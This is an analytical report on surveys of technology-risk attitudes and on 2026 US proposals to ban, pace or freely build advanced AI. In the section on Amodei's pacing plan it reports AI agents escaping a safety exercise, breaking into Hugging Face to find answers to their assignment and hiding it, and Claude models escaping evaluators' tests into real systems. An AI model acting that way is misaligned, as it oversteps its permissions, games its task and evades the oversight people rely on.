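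## Surveys of who fears technology and who wants upheaval

Surveys measure what people fear, which may differ from what is dangerous. Most Germans, for example, supported giving up nuclear power, although Jarvis and colleagues think closing the reactors did more harm than good. Surveys can also help explain why people with the same information disagree.

### Cultural cognition

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue that people judge a danger partly by what accepting it would mean for the kind of society they want, which they call cultural cognition. The idea comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, the advocate of resilience.

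Kahan's surveys place each person on two scales, according to how strongly they agree with statements like these:

| Scale | Towards the first end | Towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism to communitarianism | The government interferes too much in everyday life | The government should do more for society's goals, even if that limits individual choice |
| Hierarchy to egalitarianism | The country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | Society would be better off if wealth were more equal |

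On this theory, individualists tend to doubt dangers that would justify restricting markets, while egalitarians readily believe in dangers that rich companies create. Progressives are mostly egalitarian communitarians. Libertarians are individualists, but many also reject traditional hierarchies. Kahan usually compares egalitarian communitarians with hierarchical individualists, who resemble pro-business conservatives more than libertarians, so his results fit progressives well but libertarians less well.

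In a 2012 survey, Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Egalitarian communitarians gave it 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists about 3.2. Egalitarian communitarians also saw more danger in nuclear power. In both groups, people who knew more science and were better with numbers worried less about nuclear power, but the drop was steeper among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups was widest among the best-informed people.

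For *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked 1,500 Americans whether a highly qualified fictional scientist was a trustworthy expert. When he described climate change as a serious danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians said yes, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he doubted the danger, hierarchical individualists trusted him more than egalitarian communitarians did. The estimated gap between the two groups was roughly 50 to 70 percentage points when he wrote about climate change and 20 to 30 when he wrote about burying nuclear waste.

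In a 2009 experiment more relevant to new inventions, Kahan's team asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them had barely heard of. The cultural groups held similar views without further information, but split sharply after reading the same balanced account of the risks and benefits. Public education about AI might therefore increase disagreement.

### Doubts about the scales

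The psychologist Sander van der Linden (2016) objects that Kahan's scales confuse culture with political ideology. Their questions are about government and equality, so the answers unsurprisingly predict who wants to regulate industry. Lennart Sjöberg, who tested earlier scales based on Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, found that they explained at most about a tenth of the variation in how people perceived risks.

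The experiment with the fictional scientist also has a more innocent explanation. People who start with different beliefs would trust different experts even if they reasoned perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous and thinks a stranger is equally likely to be a real expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a bluffer, who guesses. If the stranger calls climate change dangerous, the reader should raise the chance that the stranger is an expert from 50% to 62%. If the stranger denies it, the reader should lower the chance to 26%.

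Kahan also reported that people who were good with numbers showed the most political bias when they interpreted data. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no such link in a large American sample.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, offer a simpler account that may fit libertarians better. They showed Republicans a scientific forecast of rising temperatures alongside a possible remedy. Only 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market policy, though the remedy had no bearing on whether the forecast was right. If libertarians react in the same way, some may doubt the danger of AI mainly because people keep proposing new government powers to address it.

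None of this reveals which side is right. People can believe something for a bad reason and still be correct.

### The need for chaos

The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux study people who want upheaval for its own sake. They measure this "need for chaos" by having people rate their agreement with eight statements on a seven-point scale. One is that society should be burned to the ground. Another describes fantasising about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

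In a 2018 draft paper by Petersen and his colleagues, 24% of Americans agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 40% agreed that people cannot fix their social institutions and need to tear them down and start over. But most people scored low on the full scale, which included these statements. High scorers tended to be younger and male. Many were lonely, wanted to dominate others, and felt that society denied them the status they deserved. Petersen and his colleagues think such people see disorder as a chance to gain status. In the version published in 2023, they found that high scorers were willing to share hostile rumours about both main parties.

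A 2021 study by Arceneaux and colleagues covered Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. It distinguished people who want to rebuild society from people who enjoy destruction, and found that chaos-seekers are not a single political group. The statement about tearing down institutions probably attracts both kinds, as well as some radicals who have concluded that reform does not work.

People who support a ban on superintelligence usually hope to prevent a disaster, while people with a strong need for chaos might welcome one. Their desire to destroy is not evidence for or against Kemp's or Bostrom's proposals, since a sound argument for changing the political order may attract people who like it for bad reasons.

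The scale also cannot measure Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Agreeing with a statement is much easier than attacking anyone, and some respondents are careless or joking. If 5% of them tick boxes at random and three of the seven boxes count as agreement, they add about two percentage points to the share who agree. That hardly matters for a figure of 40%, but these respondents would far outnumber a group that might make up one person in a million.

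### How many people fear extinction from AI

In 2026, American pollsters got very different answers when they asked whether AI might end humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30th, gives results for adults. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults from mid-September, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June.

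| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The risk that AI will destroy humanity is at least moderate | 63% | The Blaze |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | The Blaze |

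These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably be concerned, call the risk moderate and deny that extinction is likely. The figures measure worry, and averaging them would not estimate the true probability.

Many people who think extinction is likely do not treat AI as an urgent issue. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. People may also be worried about a different danger than AI researchers are. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

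### Slow, pause or ban

Support for restraint depends heavily on the alternative. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which 1,001 registered voters chose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults, and Public Citizen lists several of its results. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a September 2026 survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

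| What people supported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slow development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Careful development over rapid development | About 80% | Fox News |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | Public Citizen |
| A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | Common Dreams |
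| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | Public Citizen |
| A pause, when the alternative was to continue | 48% | The Blaze |
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Never developing expert-level AI | 17% | Public Citizen |

The 73%, 64% and 17% come from the same survey, so differences between samples cannot explain the gaps between them. At least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Many people apparently use either answer to say they want more caution.

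The 30% who wanted to stop looks low because another 47% chose to slow down, for a combined 77%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The gap between 68% and 48% has several possible causes. Data for Progress asked whether people supported a specific proposal, and people tend to agree with pollsters' proposals. Politico asked people to choose between two positions, one of which stressed the benefits of more powerful AI, and 22% did not know. Among those with an opinion, support was 73% in the Data for Progress poll and 61% in Politico's, so undecided respondents account for about eight of the 20 points. The other 12 may come from the wording, or from comparing likely voters with all adults.

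Politico asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51% across the six countries, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax. It also reports that nearly half of Trump voters did not want the United States to fall behind in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Some of these polls come from groups with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the Bryson Gillette survey, has campaigned for a pause. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which also wants stricter rules, reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Quinnipiac has no such stake and found even higher support for standards, so the broad result is probably sound. Support for a complete ban is much less certain.

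### Where the parties divide

Americans are less divided by party over regulating AI than over regulating business in general. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters who chose which of two outcomes of regulation worried them more. Democrats and Republicans were 34 to 40 points apart when the question was about business in general, but only four to nine points apart when it was about AI.

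The gap may be growing. YouGov (2026) asked around the start of June whether AI was advancing too quickly. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked adults a similar question in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether government had done too little to regulate AI.

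| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (June) | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast (October) | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI brings a high risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | The Pulse of NH |
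| Support for the Sanders–Casar bill | 72% | 63% | Common Dreams |

Between June and October, President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and opposed a slowdown. Some Republicans may have followed him, much as Kahan's groups split over nanotechnology once they had something to react to. But different pollsters conducted the two surveys, so the difference between their results is weak evidence that Republicans' views changed.

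The 30-point gap over inequality is nearly twice the gap over extinction. Kahan's theory would predict this, because inequality matters most to egalitarians. Ordinary political disagreement would also produce it.

Different beliefs about AI's danger may explain much of the disagreement over a pause. In Politico's September survey, 72% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate, compared with 61% of Trump voters. The gap in support for a pause was only slightly larger, at 58% to 44%.

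Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, seems partly separate from concern about AI itself, since people can oppose one over noise or electricity bills without worrying about superintelligence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area in the summer of 2026, up 12 points in a few months, while broader views of AI barely changed. The figure was 69% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* gives lower numbers from a July Politico poll, in which 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of their home.

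### Finding the libertarians

These AI polls sort people by party, by past vote or, in Fox's case, into liberals and conservatives. None of their published results separates libertarians from conservatives, or progressives from other Democrats.

The nearest substitute is the share who want government to stay out of AI. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that 13% of Trump voters would leave AI to the market. ARI (2026), a group that favours AI safeguards, surveyed 750 Republican voters. It found that 12% would allow the release of AI systems without any safety testing, voluntary or mandatory, while 71% wanted the law to require independent tests for the most advanced ones. Only 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had regulated AI too much.

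Thierer's position therefore seems to have few supporters, even on the right. But these questions would not identify a libertarian like Buterin, who accepts legal liability and possibly a pause. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten self-described libertarians said government regulation of business was necessary to protect the public.

Ordinary polls are also too small to compare the two camps. Pew found in 2014 that 11% of Americans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant, and in 2021 it classed 6% as "Progressive Left". A poll of 1,300 adults would therefore include about 143 libertarians and 78 members of the Progressive Left. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 14 points, which is larger than most of the differences between the parties in opinion on a pause.

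The best direct evidence on libertarians comes from *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed nearly 12,000 self-described libertarians who had volunteered through a website. They valued individual liberty more than liberals or conservatives did and gave less weight to other moral principles. The study was not about AI, but if libertarians in general are similar, many could accept a progressive's estimate of the danger from AI and still reject the progressive's remedy, because they object more strongly to coercion.

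## Competing plans for advanced AI

By late 2026, Americans who wanted to make advanced AI safe had three main plans to choose from. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would let companies keep improving AI, but more slowly and under supervision. The Trump administration would leave companies free to build AI.

| | Ban | Pacing | Freedom to build |
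|---|---|---|---|
| What it would break | The leading AI companies' business plans | The acceleration that comes from using AI to build better AI | Nothing directly, though fast AI progress could upset much else |
| What it would keep | The constitutional order and most existing AI | The companies, their investors and further progress | Present law and America's lead over China |
| How it should lower risk | Nobody builds the most dangerous systems | Safety research has time to catch up | A friendly country wins the race, and companies police themselves |
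| What had happened by early December 2026 | Two bills in committee | One company's voluntary delays | Federal policy, plus a voluntary accord with companies |
| What remained a promise | Everything in the bills | A legal speed limit and a deal with China | Effective self-policing |

### The terms of the Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent prohibition with a temporary pause. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

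The sponsors' earlier definition was broader. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that predates the published bill, Sanders and Casar included any system that matched human abilities across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might have covered products already on sale. The later wording is narrower but still hard to apply. Regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to something unacceptable, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out.

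The bill also covers "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Leading models have already deceived people in tests, so the ban, read strictly, could cover systems in daily use. Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign to watch for. The ban's reach would therefore depend heavily on how officials applied these provisions.

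The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

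A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold of 10^25, so a company that wanted to finish in a month would need about 10,000 chips. A data centre of that size is much easier to find than a laboratory working on mirror bacteria. But the threshold measures only the computing used to build a system, and better methods can reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they cut it by two thirds each year, after two years a company could build an equally capable system with a ninth of the computing. The head of the department could adjust the threshold every year, which partly answers Buterin's complaint that fixed thresholds go out of date. However, each reduction would bring in more companies, including smaller ones whose computers would be harder to find.

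After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release. The department could also order that a dangerous system be disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Under the bill, company decision-makers and independent individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from working in the industry for ten years. A company could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

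These powers are large but much narrower than Bostrom's global surveillance. The department would mostly watch a few companies with enormous data centres, and Congress could amend its powers or abolish it.

The greater weakness is that an American law would not stop foreign laboratories. The bill would require the department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and the sponsors would also use export controls. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. If other countries did not pause, the bill would remove the danger from American laboratories but reduce American influence over foreign ones.

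### The bill's prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but this helps the bill less than one might expect. The current versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Sanders intends to revive the proposal in the next one. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original supporter, wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on the new Congress's first day.

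Most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate. Until January 2029, President Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains that Democrats also disagree among themselves about licences, charters, liability and taxes. It predicts hearings and targeted measures rather than a comprehensive law, unless a major AI incident changes the politics.

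The party's likely leaders have other priorities. Chuck Schumer, who expects to run the Senate, has named rising electricity bills near data centres as a priority, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who will probably chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. House committee leaders have already asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though the request is not legally binding.

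A ban on superintelligence therefore looks very unlikely to become law before 2029. It could still make weaker bills seem moderate, though the experiments on radical demands give little reason to expect this. The ban has some unusual supporters, including current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that one of them, the software engineer Swante Scholz, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. In early December a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI. The campaign, which costs at least $1m, is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the group's director thinks a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time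 to write good laws.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise, broke into the company to look for answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing.

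The attack did little damage. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast assumes that agents' abilities will improve faster than control over them. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of its agents. It disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got out of an outside evaluator's tests and into real organisations' systems.

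His plan has three steps, which could happen in a different order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democracies try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian governments, and to verify them.

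Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn what goes wrong from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This kind of delay helps in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

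Amodei’s sequel of 30 November turned the plan into five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing as a general aim. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

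The most original part is the speed limit, which would require the company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

To see how the wait could work, suppose the first model takes 180 days to develop, each model halves the development time of the next, and nobody can start on the next model until the wait is over.

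| Wait after each model | Days until the sixth model is ready | Most models possible in a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354 | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 424 | 26 |
| 60 days | 654 | 6 |
| 90 days | 804 | 4 |

Without a wait, the tenth model would take less than nine hours. A wait makes a large difference only once development is fast, which is when people would most need time to study a new system. It would not limit the gain in capability from one model to the next. A company could also keep working with older models during the wait, so the real delay would probably be shorter than in the table.

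The 60-day wait delays the sixth model by 300 days, close to the extra year that Amodei wants. But he writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay could use up most or all of their lead. He answers that the United States can hold China back in other ways, and he supports three bills that Mowshowitz also favours, including one on chip security. Pacing therefore depends on either stricter controls against China or an agreement with it. Amodei has compared a joint speed limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and called it just on the edge of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

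### Who would set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but does not want AI companies to regulate themselves. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public despite its worries.

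Karpf's objection is strongest against the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require those supervisors and can punish the banks. Karpf expects that evaluators at Anthropic will either earn far less than the people they check, and so apply for jobs there, or depend on the same funders. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also cites the former competition regulator Lina Khan, who says the Federal Trade Commission could already enforce the law more aggressively against AI companies.

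Amodei's proposals partly answer Karpf's claim that he asks only for rules his company already follows. He wants the government to require evaluators at every leading company, and the waiting period he proposes for everyone is more than four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic now imposes on itself. But a rule that slows every company equally also helps the leader stay ahead. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, but Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that it had been offering Congress a draft bill that was similar to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan safety bill, but weaker.

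Anthropic's own steps are the only pacing observed so far, and outsiders have seen little of it. The company says it has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The article concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but it is much less clear that it hurt Anthropic, because the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

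The heads of rival companies have talked about restraint more than they have practised it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the first essay. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI later proposed measuring the pace by how well models predict text during training. Companies would need a common measure like this to keep to any limit on the pace. Google, meanwhile, has released four leading models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits.

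Companies that slowed down together could also be breaking the law, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption so that companies can talk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers may struggle to show that similar public statements were an agreement, particularly because the companies kept releasing models. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to advise against private talks. If Congress imposed the same waiting period on everyone, companies would not need to agree on anything, which is a further argument for law over voluntary coordination.

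Critics on opposite sides find the plan inadequate. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI behave but never how to keep regulators in check. He fears that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Mowshowitz strongly supports keeping liability and state laws but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution can make superintelligence acceptably safe.

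### The case for freedom to build

Federal policy in 2026 favours speed. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, though it also includes measures against threats to national security. Trump signed an order in June that set up a voluntary process for companies to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he told the United Nations that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reports. He seems to have meant AI in general, because he also ordered officials to start calling AI "super intelligence".

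Trump's main argument is that whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins overall. Whether racing makes the world safer depends on which danger is greater, that a hostile state gets there first or that the winner loses control of the system. In an invented example, racing might cut the chance of the first from 30% to 10% but raise the chance of the second from 5% to 20%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and independent, racing is slightly safer, because the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, compared with 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%, without racing. If racing instead raises the chance of losing control to 30%, the chance of avoiding both falls to 63%, and racing is more dangerous. Anyone who considers human extinction worse than foreign dominance should be more reluctant to race than someone who considers them equally bad.

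The administration wants America to win the competition over advanced AI and is willing to use state power to achieve that. Its policy appeals to some libertarians but is not libertarian. For example, the Defense Department tried to cut Anthropic off from other firms, a sharp departure from free-market principles.

Libertarians object to the ban on different grounds. Reason and Adam Thierer both oppose bans on AI. A compulsory charter would also reverse the burden of proof Thierer wants, because companies would have to show that their systems were safe. The treatment of Anthropic strengthens the libertarian case. If a department could revoke a company's charter, disable its products and take its assets, any president who disliked the company could use those powers against it.

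That is a good argument for strict limits on the department, such as quick appeals to independent courts, but a weaker one for having no rules, because the same president can already threaten companies without a new department. Libertarians also have options between a ban and the status quo. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. This suits libertarians, who prefer courts to permits. Another option is Dean Ball's proposal for a narrow law against AI developing its successors without human oversight, which has much the same aim as Amodei's speed limit.

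### Conservatives who want restraint

Some of the most determined support for restraint comes from the right, so AI policy is hard to treat as a contest between libertarians and progressives. Steve Bannon and Sanders have allied against data centres and have also called for a slowdown. Some Republicans in Congress have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI, and in September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills.

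Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but said he preferred "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had urged Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to agree on an enforceable, verifiable deal. Trump has told the United Nations that he opposes any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

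Conservatives and progressives can agree to stop a technology for different reasons, but it is harder for them to agree on what should happen next. A traditional conservative may want a halt to protect work, family and religion but still dislike a new cabinet department. Sanders would also create a public investment fund through a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, a plan many of his allies on this issue would reject. The alliance therefore looks more useful for passing a simple restriction than for running an industry.

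### Could a halt be undone?

Opponents of a ban often fear that it would last forever. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, considers permanent stagnation unlikely. But according to a 30 November 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a pause may permanently end the chance of success.

Grace's view fits the history of earlier bans and treaties. The pause on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months, and governments have abandoned several nuclear treaties. Keeping a technology out of the world permanently would require every later generation in every capable country to keep choosing restraint. A ban with a 2% chance of being lifted each year would last 50 years on average and have a 13% chance of lasting a century.

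A halt could last much longer for two reasons. If a ban required a world authority with power over every country's computers, the authority could outlive the reason for it, as Caplan fears. People may also get used to living without the technology, while researchers change careers and companies close. That would make it slower to start again, though not impossible as long as published papers and older systems survive.

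The Sanders–Casar pause could also last longer than its sponsors intend, because it has a condition for ending but no end date. If a president refused to fill posts in the new department, or Congress refused to fund them, the department might never be fully staffed and the pause would continue. A president who wanted to end the pause quickly could instead staff the department with people who wrote weak rules. A fixed end date that Congress could extend would keep neglect from prolonging the pause, but it would also let the pause lapse by accident, so the choice depends on which mistake would be harder to correct.

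Even a temporary halt would have permanent effects. Resuming research would not help people who had died waiting for a cure that AI could have found. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A country that stopped alone might also lose its place to a rival. On the other hand, nobody could undo human extinction, and people may be unable to switch off a superintelligence that resists. A legislature can repeal a ban it regrets, though with real losses, unless it has created an enforcer too strong to dismiss.

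The ease of repeal is also a problem for people who want a permanent ban, because a later Congress could end it, perhaps just as superintelligence becomes cheap enough to tempt everyone. Anyone who believes superintelligence can never be safe would need something stronger than the Sanders–Casar bill, and would then have to answer Caplan's argument.
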